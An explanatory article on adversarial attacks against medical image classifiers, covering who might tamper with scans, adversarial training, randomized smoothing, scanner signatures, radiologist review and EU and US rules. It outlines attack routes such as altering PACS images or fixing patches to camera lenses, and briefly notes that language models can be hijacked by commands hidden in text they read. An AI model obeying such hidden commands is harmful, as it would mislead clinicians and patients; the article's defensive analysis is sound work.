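Most hospitals keep their scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which passes them between scanners, workstations and analysis software in a standard file format called DICOM. Levy and colleagues describe how an intruder could enter such a system over the internet, through the hospital's Wi-Fi, or by reaching the equipment in person. The entry point determines what the intruder can alter. A scanner's workstation gives access to that machine's images, a radiologist's workstation to that doctor's cases, and the central server to all the scans.

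In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues inserted tumours into CT scans. Those images were forgeries rather than adversarial examples, because the visible disease changed, but the work showed that an intruder can alter a hospital's scans.

Viewing scans is much easier than altering them. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images online that anyone could open without hacking tools. An outsider could use such images to train a substitute classifier, but would still need a way to get an altered image into the hospital's system. A clinic that submits its own images to an insurer's software already controls them, so it doesn't have this problem.

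### Who would gain

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019) that the most likely attackers already work in health care. American insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and doctors and hospitals already adjust what they submit. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Others stay within the rules. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to list the conditions that make up "metabolic syndrome" instead of billing for the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably refuse that claim.

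Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe how this contest could lead to adversarial examples. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest clinic might first send a photograph of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer then checked that each photograph showed the right patient, the clinic could invisibly alter the genuine photograph instead. In an earlier paper, Finlayson and colleagues explain that the altered photograph might pass this check because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can identify a person almost like a fingerprint, and an adversarial perturbation need not disturb the identifying details.

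Insurers could also benefit from an attack. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier found diabetic eye disease could save money by altering images of mild cases so that the classifier missed them. A company testing a drug could alter the scans taken after treatment to make tumours appear to shrink. A doctor might have a more sympathetic motive, choosing particular words or codes to keep an automated system from refusing an opioid prescription that the doctor believes the patient needs.

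### The case that simpler crimes are likelier

Matthew Lungren, of Stanford University's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, was unconvinced. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). Finlayson said in the same article that a malicious doctor would have far more effective ways to kill someone than altering a cancer diagnosis.

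Finlayson conceded more in his answers to critics, Finlayson (2019), *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*. He called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software to approve anything. He ranked adversarial attacks well below other problems, such as classifiers that fail on new groups of patients. He also said that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, yet few people seemed motivated to do it. A physician who would not send a doctored image might still pick the most favourable of several genuine ones, or rotate a photograph slightly.

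Newer software may also be easier to attack. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes attacks on language models, which do not clearly separate instructions from data. An attacker can hide a command in text the model will read, without needing gradients or a substitute network.

These objections are strongest where a person reads every scan or nobody checks for swapped images. They are weaker where software alone decides whether to pay, the sender profits from the decision, and the insurer already checks for swapped images. Finlayson's observation about insurers also dates from 2019, when regulators had just begun to approve diagnostic image software.

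### No confirmed incident

The *Science* article reported that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and no confirmed case has come to light since. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* claims that an intruder altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an English hospital trust, and that the trust confirmed the incident in May 2026. The report is not reliable evidence, because it names neither the trust nor the software vendor, and no hospital or regulator is known to have confirmed the story. It also says that the attack produced confident negative results, but that the vendor noticed it because too many scores fell in the middle of the range.

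The attacks hospitals do report are data breaches and ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal files and demand payment. Levy and colleagues write that more than 500 health care organisations reported breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable and reports new security guidelines from two American imaging societies.

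The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A successful attack leaves a normal-looking scan and a wrong answer, which staff could easily mistake for an ordinary error. Without a trusted record of the original file, investigators might have nothing to compare the scan with.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier itself resistant. Ordinary training looks for the network settings θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the settings that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

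$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attack is the maximization inside the brackets, and training is the minimization outside them. Developers cannot compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it, usually with a few steps of PGD on each image. They then adjust the network to classify the altered images correctly and repeat this with new attacks. With ten PGD steps, each round of training takes roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual.

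For a linear classifier the maximum has an exact formula, which shows why accuracy on clean images often suffers. Let *y* be +1 or −1 and *s* the score, so that *ys* is positive when the answer is right. The worst perturbation lowers *ys* by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L = \ln\!\Big(1+e^{-(ys\,-\,\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|)}\Big)$$

In the earlier example with 150,528 input values and an average weight of 0.01, changing each value by at most one grey level could move the score by 5.9. An image with a correct score of 3 has an ordinary loss of 0.05 but a worst-case loss of 2.95. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by shrinking the weights, and the formula shows which ones to remove. Suppose an input value averages *m* above its midpoint in one class and *m* below it in the other. Giving it a weight *w* adds at most *m*|*w*| to the average of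 *ys* but lets an attack subtract up to ε|*w*|. If *m* is smaller than ε, using the value lowers the average worst-case *ys*.

With a budget of one grey level, this rule would remove the hypothetical X-ray pattern described earlier, which identified nearly every patient correctly but differed from its midpoint by only half a grey level. Adversarial training discards such information even when it comes from the disease.

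### Gains and costs on medical data

Mouton and colleagues' attack-resistant classifiers fit this account. They did far better than ordinary classifiers under attack but were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on clean images. *SafeMed-R1* reports that its adversarially trained model kept about 84% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 25% for standard models. However, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of the field, concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance and often makes it less accurate overall.

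Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the training costs *c* percentage points on clean scans and gains *g* points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked scans exceeds

$$r = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With a loss of 2 points and a gain of 60, that share is about 3%. If one scan in 1,000 is altered, a hospital with 100,000 scans would avoid about 60 errors on attacked images and make about 2,000 more on genuine ones. This count weights all errors equally, although an attacker may choose the most harmful ones. It also leaves out that Mouton and colleagues' resistant classifiers did better on blurred and noisy images, which are far more common than attacks.

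Methods that need less computation give less protection. Li and Liu added random noise to the training images of their breast pathology classifier instead of computing attacks. Overall accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 98.7% to 98.1%, but accuracy on cancer images under FGSM rose only from 11.0% (10 of 91) to 27.5% (25 of 91). Random noise rarely changes an image in the direction that does the most damage, so a network trained on it learns little about the worst case.

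Cleaning images before the model processes them also has mixed results. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* tested this on a network that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland. One attack lowered the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one from 0.76 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. Standard image processing recovered part of the loss. Against a second attack, none of the defences produced a statistically significant recovery.

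### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because a stronger attack may succeed where PGD failed. Randomized smoothing provides one. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change if the attacker's perturbation is shorter than

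$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, which must be more than half. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, so this limit differs from a budget for each pixel.

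The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker changes an image slightly, most of the noisy copies the program might draw from it could also have come from the original. The share of votes for each diagnosis can therefore change only gradually, so overturning a large majority takes a large perturbation. The proof holds however the attacker finds the perturbation, so it covers all such attacks, including adaptive ones.

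The next table applies the formula to an image of 150,528 pixel values, each from 0 to 1, with noise of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. The last column shows how much each value could change if the attacker spread the perturbation evenly.

| Share of copies with the winning answer | Guaranteed length | Change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.21 grey levels |
| 99% | 0.58 | 0.38 grey levels |
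| 99.9% | 0.77 | 0.51 grey levels |

Even when nearly all the noisy copies receive the same answer, that answer isn't guaranteed to hold if every pixel changes by one grey level, a change of length 1.52. With the same noise, a guarantee would require fewer than one copy in a billion to receive a different answer, and confirming such a low rate would take billions of runs. Doubling the noise lowers the required agreement to 99.9%, but its standard deviation is then half the range from black to white, enough to hide many signs of disease.

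The guarantee covers larger changes when they are confined to a small area. At 99% agreement, it covers a change of about 8.6 grey levels to every value in a 10 × 10 pixel square.

A certified diagnosis can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that a small change will not alter it. The certificate itself has a small chance of being mistaken, because the program estimates *p* from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified against changes of length up to 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs.

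### Changes larger than the budget

Neither method guarantees anything about changes outside its limit, and many realistic changes fall outside it. Rotating a skin photograph by a few degrees moves the edges of the mole, so some pixels change by dozens of grey levels. The *Science* article points out that precise rotations can fool modern networks, and that a dermatologist could hold the camera at almost any angle without committing obvious fraud. An adversarial patch can replace part of an image, and a diffusion model can redraw the whole scan.

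Adversarial training sometimes helps against changes outside the limits set during training, as Mouton and colleagues' results on degraded images suggest. But the benefit is unpredictable, and the method did little against the X-rays that Pal and colleagues made with a diffusion model. Developers can include rotations or patches in training, but they have to anticipate each kind of change.

### Signing scans at the scanner

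A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a file, however small or realistic the change. Levy and colleagues recommend this approach, and the DICOM format already has a field for signatures. It works in four steps:

- The scanner runs the finished file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different code.
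- The scanner combines the code with a private key, a secret number that it never shares, to produce the signature. It stores the signature with the scan.
- Before analysing the scan, the diagnostic software computes the code again from the file it has received.
- The software uses the scanner's public key, which anyone may know, to check that the signature matches that code. If it doesn't match, the software refuses the scan.

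An attacker who changes the image can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key. The *Science* article suggests a simpler method, in which the scanner stores only the hash at capture. The hospital would then have to keep the hashes somewhere the attacker can't reach, since anyone can compute a new hash for an altered file.

The signature check tests whether a file is identical, bit for bit, to the one that was signed. The result doesn't depend on how genuine the image or its features look, so the attacks that defeat anomaly detectors don't work against it. It also gives the attacker no score to lower gradually. Unlike a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate, it doesn't reject genuine scans because the patient is unusual.

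### Where signatures fail

A signature protects a scan only after the scanner signs it. Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 paper describes an eye doctor who fixes an adversarial patch to the camera lens, so every photograph contains the patch and carries a valid signature. In pathology, Wang and colleagues, who attacked foundation models with a single noise pattern, warn that someone could tamper with slide holders or the thin glass covers on tissue samples before a scanner digitises them. A fraudster might also print an altered image and photograph the print with a camera that signs its pictures. Fine perturbations may not survive printing and rephotographing, but Kurakin and colleagues found that some adversarial photographs still fooled a classifier after printing.

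Patient records are harder to protect because they aren't captured all at once. A laboratory machine could sign a blood result, but people type in diagnosis codes, and some may have a motive to mislead. Signing a code would prove who entered it but wouldn't prove that the patient has the disease.

Legitimate processing also breaks signatures. Hospitals compress scans, crop them, convert them to other formats and remove patients' names before sharing them, and each step changes the file. To deal with this, every program in the chain can check the signature it receives and sign the version it produces. This preserves the record of who changed what, but an intruder who controls any one of those programs can then sign an altered scan. Checking the scanner's original signature inside the diagnostic software, just before it resizes the image, leaves fewer places to attack.

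The largest obstacle may be adoption. Levy and colleagues report that only some scanners can create signatures, and a signature has no effect unless the receiving software checks it. If that software also accepts unsigned scans from older machines, an attacker can delete the signature. Hospital systems change slowly. As late as 2013, most American hospitals still used a 1978 edition of the standard disease codes, although a replacement had existed since 1990.

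Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to such checks on different grounds. Staff who work with automated systems often adjust what they enter to correct a bad decision. Slee argues that a check against tampering would block these adjustments along with the fraud. It would also favour insurers, since it would be aimed at doctors as the likely attackers and would leave the insurer's own behaviour unexamined. The objection is stronger for billing codes and written notes than for scans, because a doctor who disagrees with a classifier can say so in the report and has little legitimate reason to change the pixels. Some form of appeal would still be needed where software is used to decide what an insurer pays for.

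Where signatures are not available, ordinary security measures reduce the risk. Levy and colleagues recommend encrypting traffic within the PACS and updating its software regularly. They argue that medical imaging has an advantage over fields such as malware detection, where the attacker usually supplies the input. That advantage applies against intruders, but not against a clinic that sends its own images to an insurer, since the clinic supplies the input.

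### Human review

Small perturbations fool the classifier but leave the visible signs of disease unchanged, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently should reach the same diagnosis as on the original, even without noticing the attack. Zhou and colleagues tested only whether radiologists could spot altered mammograms, and left the effect on radiologists' diagnoses to future research.

The protection depends on the reader forming an independent opinion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Although the study did not involve an adversarial attack,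 an attack would also present the reader with a normal-looking scan and a mistaken recommendation.

Recording the radiologist's opinion before showing the classifier's answer should reduce this effect, but it uses up some of the time that the software is meant to save. It also produces a useful record of disagreements, though a disagreement is not a reliable sign of an attack. If the radiologist and the classifier normally disagree on 8% of scans and one scan in 1,000 is altered, only about 1.2% of the disagreements would come from attacks, even if the classifier got every altered scan wrong.

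Borderline cases are harder to protect. Specialists often disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, so an attacker who alters only doubtful images can influence many decisions without producing an obviously wrong answer. Review also can't help when nobody looks at the image, as when an insurer automates approvals to save labour. The *Science* article describes these approvals as the most tempting decisions to manipulate.

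### What regulators require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack.

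The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the date in the current amended text.

The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* expects the Act's rules on transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale to shape how hospitals use AI in radiology. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

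In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers of these devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is not binding in itself, but its recommendations include verifying that nobody has modified incoming data in transit or in storage, which is the purpose of a digital signature. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider.

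NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives regulators and developers common terms for attacks but imposes no requirements. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main ways to reduce evasion. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change to an input within a set limit can alter a network's answer, but it is difficult to apply to large networks.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued against keeping vulnerable classifiers off the market until they are fully resistant, because patients could lose more from the delay than from the attacks. They also warned that early rules might guard against the wrong threats. Slee replied that delaying safeguards has drawbacks too, because a hospital that ignores their future cost when it buys the software will overestimate its savings. Requiring new scanners to sign their images would avoid part of this dispute, since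 a signature works the same way whichever classifier reads the scan.

The FDA's cybersecurity requirements largely do not cover software that only processes insurance claims, because US law excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device. The requirements therefore do not apply to many of the systems for which the *Science* article found the clearest financial motive for an attack.
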